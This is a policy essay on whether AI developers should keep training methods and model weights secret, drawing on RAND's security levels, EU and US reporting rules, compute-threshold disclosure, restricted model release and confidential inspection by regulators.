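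The argument is weaker for training methods that cost little to use, such as R1's reinforcement learning and Muennighoff's thousand examples. If an American laboratory published a cheap way to make an open-weight model better at writing attacks, criminals could try it within days. A short description of such a method could therefore be more dangerous to publish than the full dimensions of a giant model. But Chinese companies have already published many cheap methods, so secrecy at American laboratories protects people only from methods that Chinese companies haven't found or have chosen to withhold.

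Some smaller states can also afford tens of thousands of chips but have few people who have ever trained a leading model. A full recipe would probably help a Gulf monarchy more than it would help China, which already has experienced engineers, or a gang, which has no data centre. Withholding the recipe may well delay such states longer than it delays China. This fairly small group of countries is the main exception to the critics' claim for now, but if companies stopped releasing weights, withholding would matter more to everyone without a strong model of their own.

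### What officials are told

Governments can be nearly as uninformed as the public. Toner told the senators that companies decide whether to share information about how fast AI is advancing, and share it when and how it suits them. She said this put the US government at a "huge disadvantage". But the government has some small voluntary programmes with the companies, including at CAISI and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. The officials who run them may know a good deal that members of Congress do not.

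The US government briefly had a stronger rule. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report to it on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed that threshold, came out a month later. Toner pointed out that the government could still use the Act to make companies share information through secure channels, so its lack of information is partly its own choice.

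The European Union requires more. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and obliges their developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This must describe the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process, the origin of the data and the compute. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk". The public receives only a summary of the training data.

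Under the Act, officials in Brussels have the right to ask for facts about American models that most American legislators cannot see. It is hard to judge how much the officials actually know, because the companies write the documentation, the officials have to keep trade secrets confidential, and outsiders can't easily find out how often the AI Office asks or whether the answers are complete. But a developer can leave a training detail out of its papers and still have to give it to a regulator on request, which also gives spies another place to look for it.

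### Oversight without trade secrets

Confidential reporting would matter less if overseers did not need training details. The transparency index partly supports Toner's view that most of what overseers need overlaps little with trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 60 per cent on risks and 80 per cent on safeguards but zero on compute, so a company can evidently report much about safety without disclosing how it trains its models.

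Test results are harder to separate from training data than Toner's lists suggest. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 publish results of capability tests, but none adequately discloses how far the test questions overlap with its training data. A model trained on the questions may score well from memory. An outsider would need access to the data to check, and she counts full datasets among the more sensitive kinds of information. An auditor could compare the questions with the data on the company's premises and publish only the amount of overlap.

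Total training compute is on neither Toner's list of trade secrets nor her list of what overseers need, but it belongs on both. Legislators use it to decide which companies have to follow which rules. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the margin of error were as wide as the one for GPT-4, outsiders often could not tell whether a model exceeded either threshold. They would have to trust the developer, or a regulator who had seen the figure.

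The same number could help a rival, though not by much. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain level of performance, then learned that an American one had needed only 10^26. It would know that a threefold saving was possible, which is a good reason to keep looking, much as o1's announcement was, but it would still have to find the method. A developer with an unusually efficient method therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold its compute figure, while one that used more compute than everyone else gives away much less by publishing it.

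Companies could largely meet both needs by publishing a range. If a developer disclosed only that a model was trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, everyone would know which legal thresholds it had passed. The middle of that range would be within a factor of about 3.2 of the true figure, which is close to Epoch's best grade and about ten times more precise than its estimate for GPT-4. The rival in the example would not learn about the threefold saving, because both laboratories' figures fall in the same range.

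Even with an exact compute figure, a regulator would have only part of what it needs to know about a model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, yet GPT-5 was the more capable model. A regulator that ranked the two models' capabilities by compute alone would have put them in the wrong order.

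## Could secrecy be made to hold against a state?

A laboratory that keeps losing secrets could guard them better instead of publishing them. The security it needs depends on the thief, since measures that stop an amateur may not even slow an intelligence service. In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report draws on interviews with about thirty experts in security and AI. It sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a level of security to match each class.

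| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time for one operation | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers seeking easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
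| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

RAND grouped disloyal employees with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes about the same investment. The employees have far less money, but they are already inside the organization.

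The levels offer less protection than their names suggest. A company at level 4 can probably stop most of a state's ordinary operations, but the leading states can each mount more than a hundred of these a year. If a company's defences stopped 95 per cent of such operations and a state made ten independent attempts, the state would have about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Level 5 covers operations against the few targets a state wants most, and RAND says only that a company at this level "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

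### What each level requires

At level 2, a company keeps its weights only on servers and follows the industry's best practices everywhere. At level 3, it also protects against its own employees by limiting how many of them can reach the weights and making those few work through software that lets them use a model without copying it. At level 4, it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software, and these include a cap on how fast data can leave. It also vets its investors.

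At level 5, the company keeps all weights that are not serving customers on a network with no outside connection, and protects them as strictly as the US government protects its most sensitive intelligence. If an important service breaks down, it stays down until staff can repair it without connecting an outside device. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence in case some fail, with two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

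In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5. Engineers still had to develop some of the equipment, particularly for running a model that customers use over the internet, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

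Since then, people have begun to plan for level 5 in detail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with leading AI laboratories and government partners, adds requirements to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. Its writers acknowledge that some of the added requirements depart significantly from current practice. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to improve hardware, software, buildings and staff vetting. The programme would give the government and the companies the option of level 5 if they came to need it.

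### Where the companies stand

Evidence about companies' present security is thin, since they have good reason not to publish their weaknesses. The most recent assessment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel on protecting methods, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026). They think many developers probably meet levels 1 and 2 already, but they relied on expert opinion and published sources and did not inspect any company. They expect that an ordinary business could reach level 3, since defence contractors already take similar precautions.

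Other accounts are less favourable. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, said that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this does not meet RAND's level 2. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes an investigation by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government and had unusual access to people inside the industry. Gladstone found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development and thought that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to some weights and architectures. Arnold cites these findings to argue for much tighter control, but Gladstone's view that access was probable is much weaker evidence than a documented theft.

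Anthropic made one of the clearer commitments in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said its new protections should stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In RAND's terms, it was aiming below level 5, and probably below level 4. This was the company's own description of its goal, not an outside test of whether it had met it.

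On this evidence, the leading companies are probably at about level 2 or 3. None of it suggests that any of them could keep a secret from a state that badly wanted it.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Suppose that a laboratory lets only 10 gigabytes of data a day leave the machines that hold its model. A 2-terabyte weights file would take

2,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 200 days

to get out, which gives the security staff more than six months to notice. The same limit would do nothing for a secret that fits in one sentence. If the sentence is 200 characters long, 50 million like it could leave in a single day, and an employee could simply remember it.

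Even for weights, RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate users, and others thought they would be both ineffective and very disruptive. How practical a limit is depends largely on how many people use the model. Text takes up about four bytes per token, so 10 gigabytes a day would carry 2.5 billion tokens of answers, which is plenty for a research team. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes, twice the size of the weights file. To keep the 200-day delay, its owner would have to divide the service among at least 400 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit.

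Weights are also easier to protect than methods. Most employees who use a model never need to read the file itself, so the company can keep it in a few closely watched places. But researchers improving the model and engineers making it run faster need to know its architecture, and methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in a conference talk or casual conversation.

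A very valuable method can still be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei similarly said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He was asking the US government for help against Chinese spies, and outsiders cannot check the figure. It is plausible, though, because a company that spends $1 billion on training would save $100 million with a method that cut the compute it needed by a tenth.

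Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a rival with enough chips and engineers can use a stolen method in every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it could be reasonable for a company to guard its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. That company might therefore protect this year's model but leave exposed some of the methods it will use in next year's.

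Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. Level 3 makes these divisions formal, with a list of who may know each secret, and level 4 enforces them with encryption, so that a spy on the staff can reach only one group of secrets. At level 5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive groups may work on another. This is difficult because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different parts of a project. For example, someone working on a model's memory may need to know how a colleague plans to train it.

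### Aschenbrenner's lockdown

Aschenbrenner thinks methods can be protected despite these difficulties. In *Situational Awareness* he estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of a breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. The laboratory could vet them, separate them from other staff and watch them closely.

He points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their methods secret although an employee could give away the most valuable ones in an hour of conversation. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because in April 2024, two months before he published, Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, accusing them of taking a very profitable strategy. The parties later settled. Trading firms also commonly make departing staff wait before joining a competitor, which AI companies in California generally cannot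 do.

Against a state's full effort, Aschenbrenner wants much more:

- data centres with no outside connection and the physical security of a military base, including those that serve customers;
- secure government-style rooms for all research staff;
- security clearances, regular integrity tests and constant monitoring;
- approval from several people before anyone runs code;
- repeated attempts by the National Security Agency or a similar body to break in.

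He thinks this is possible only with government help, because a company cannot imprison people for leaking and has little experience of fighting intelligence services. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

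Aschenbrenner also gives a historical example of secrecy working against a state. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against. The German bomb programme turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. But some historians think German officials rejected graphite mainly because purifying it would have cost too much. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the effect of secrecy, Fermi's result was much easier to protect than a method that an AI company shares with hundreds of employees. Few people knew the result, and none of them was a German spy.

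### What strict security costs

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research, perhaps by 10 per cent, but he thinks the country would still gain because American laboratories would keep their lead instead of losing all of it to theft. He regards this as a collective problem, because a single company that slows down may lose customers to a less careful competitor. He also thinks companies that tighten security gradually will lose less time than those that wait for the government to impose it in a crisis.

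His argument works best against a rival that mostly copies. If American research slows by a tenth, such a rival has less to steal and slows down too. A rival that makes its own discoveries does not, and the cost grows every year. If methods normally become three times as efficient each year, a laboratory working at 90 per cent speed would need

3^0.1 ≈ 1.12

times as much compute after one year as it would have needed at full speed, and 1.25 times as much after two. In the earlier example, shutting out every spy was worth about 16 per cent more compute, so the slowdown would cancel the benefit within a year and a half. Both results rest on invented numbers. But R1 suggests that Chinese laboratories can discover a good deal for themselves, which makes strict security look more expensive.

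Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' level 4 includes strict rules for staff on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, company review of publications, and compulsory holidays so that a colleague can notice anything odd while someone is away. At level 5, nobody works on the protected methods from home, and some staff may have to live on site. Many researchers could earn as much elsewhere without accepting these conditions, and those who left would take what they knew with them.

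A rule that required security clearances would probably hurt foreign-born researchers most, because the US government generally gives clearances only to citizens. The rule could exclude people the laboratories depend on, and some might go to work for Chinese companies, which would create the leak it was supposed to prevent. Toner therefore asked the senators for "a scalpel", not "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She wants companies to identify particular people who should not have access to the most sensitive secrets, and to monitor those who do. State employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring staff this closely, so she suggested that Congress consider removing such obstacles.

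Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people need the details of a breakthrough. A company could vet that many people thoroughly without treating thousands as suspects, but it would first have to stop sharing the details with the thousands. Vetting can also fail, because a spy may have a clean record, and an honest employee may become disloyal or come under pressure from a foreign government years after passing the checks.

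Tighter security can also reduce outside scrutiny. Employees who could go to prison for leaking a training method might hesitate to report a danger they could not explain without describing the method. Fewer people would know enough about the whole system to notice a danger, and a company or government could classify embarrassing facts along with sensitive ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers in their level 2 measures, so companies need not treat every report of wrongdoing as a leak. This protection would matter more at the higher levels, where staff have fewer people to confide in.

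### Keeping a model off the market

Strict internal security does not stop distillation, but a developer can prevent it by not selling access to the general public. Anthropic has done this with its Mythos models, which it says nobody has tried to distil. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own monitoring and covers only a few months, but it is plausible because a company can check the identities of a few dozen customers much more carefully than those of millions, and can more easily notice if one starts collecting answers in bulk.

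Restricted release should also make weights easier to guard. RAND points out that a model on general sale must always be online, which limits how far its owner can isolate it. A model with few users can run on fewer machines, and a strict limit on outgoing data would inconvenience few people.

However, a rival that cannot query a model has more reason to steal it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that models still inside the companies are the most important to protect, and warns that foreign hackers could end up knowing more about them than American officials do. Restricted release can therefore leave the public and the government less informed without hindering a capable thief, unless the company also improves its security and tells officials what it has built.

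Much of the burden falls on customers who are not on the developer's list. A hospital, a small software firm or a foreign government has to use a weaker model while its competitors or adversaries may have the stronger one. The developer also gives up revenue, so it is likely to widen access once a competitor offers something similar, and distillers can then start training on the model's outputs. Screening ordinary customers more strictly is less drastic but would probably turn away some legitimate ones.

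Outside testers lose some of their independence when a release is restricted. Government testers can still be included, as when AISI tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability. But a university group that doubts a developer's claims has to ask that developer for access, and may hesitate to publish results that could lead the developer to refuse it next time. Developers could reduce this problem by letting an outside body choose some of the testers and by promising not to withdraw access over unfavourable findings. A few dozen more accounts for testers would add little to the risk of distillation if the developer monitored them like any others.

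### Disclosure under guard

Arnold, a political scientist who has written a book on the harm of excessive government secrecy, would combine secrecy with oversight. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose information and evaluate safety, while the state enforced secrecy for the weights and new algorithms and architectures. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centres, cleared staff, and a classification system that treats the methods as state secrets. He is right that transparency alone cannot stop espionage, but that does not mean secrecy requires keeping officials or auditors uninformed.

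Confidential disclosure carries some risk because anyone who learns a secret could leak it. Five auditors would add 2.5 per cent to the number of people who knew a method if 200 employees already knew it, but 25 per cent if only 20 did. Inspection also conflicts more fundamentally with the strictest security, level 5, under which nobody may move between the most sensitive groups of secrets. An inspector judging whether a whole model is safe may have to see several of these groups. The company could give each inspector one part to examine and have them combine their conclusions without exchanging technical details.

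Officials would not need to store most of the details either. Hackers have stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, and a central archive of training recipes would also be an attractive target. An inspector could read the recipe on the company's premises and take away only a finding, such as whether the training compute exceeded a legal threshold. A spy who stole that finding would learn little about how to build the model.

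These arrangements are useful only if the company has good security. A developer that doesn't publish its methods but gives hundreds of employees access to them has made oversight harder while gaining little protection against a state. If it restricted access to the few dozen people who needed it and guarded the methods well, it would have a stronger reason for not publishing them, and it could still let an inspector examine them.
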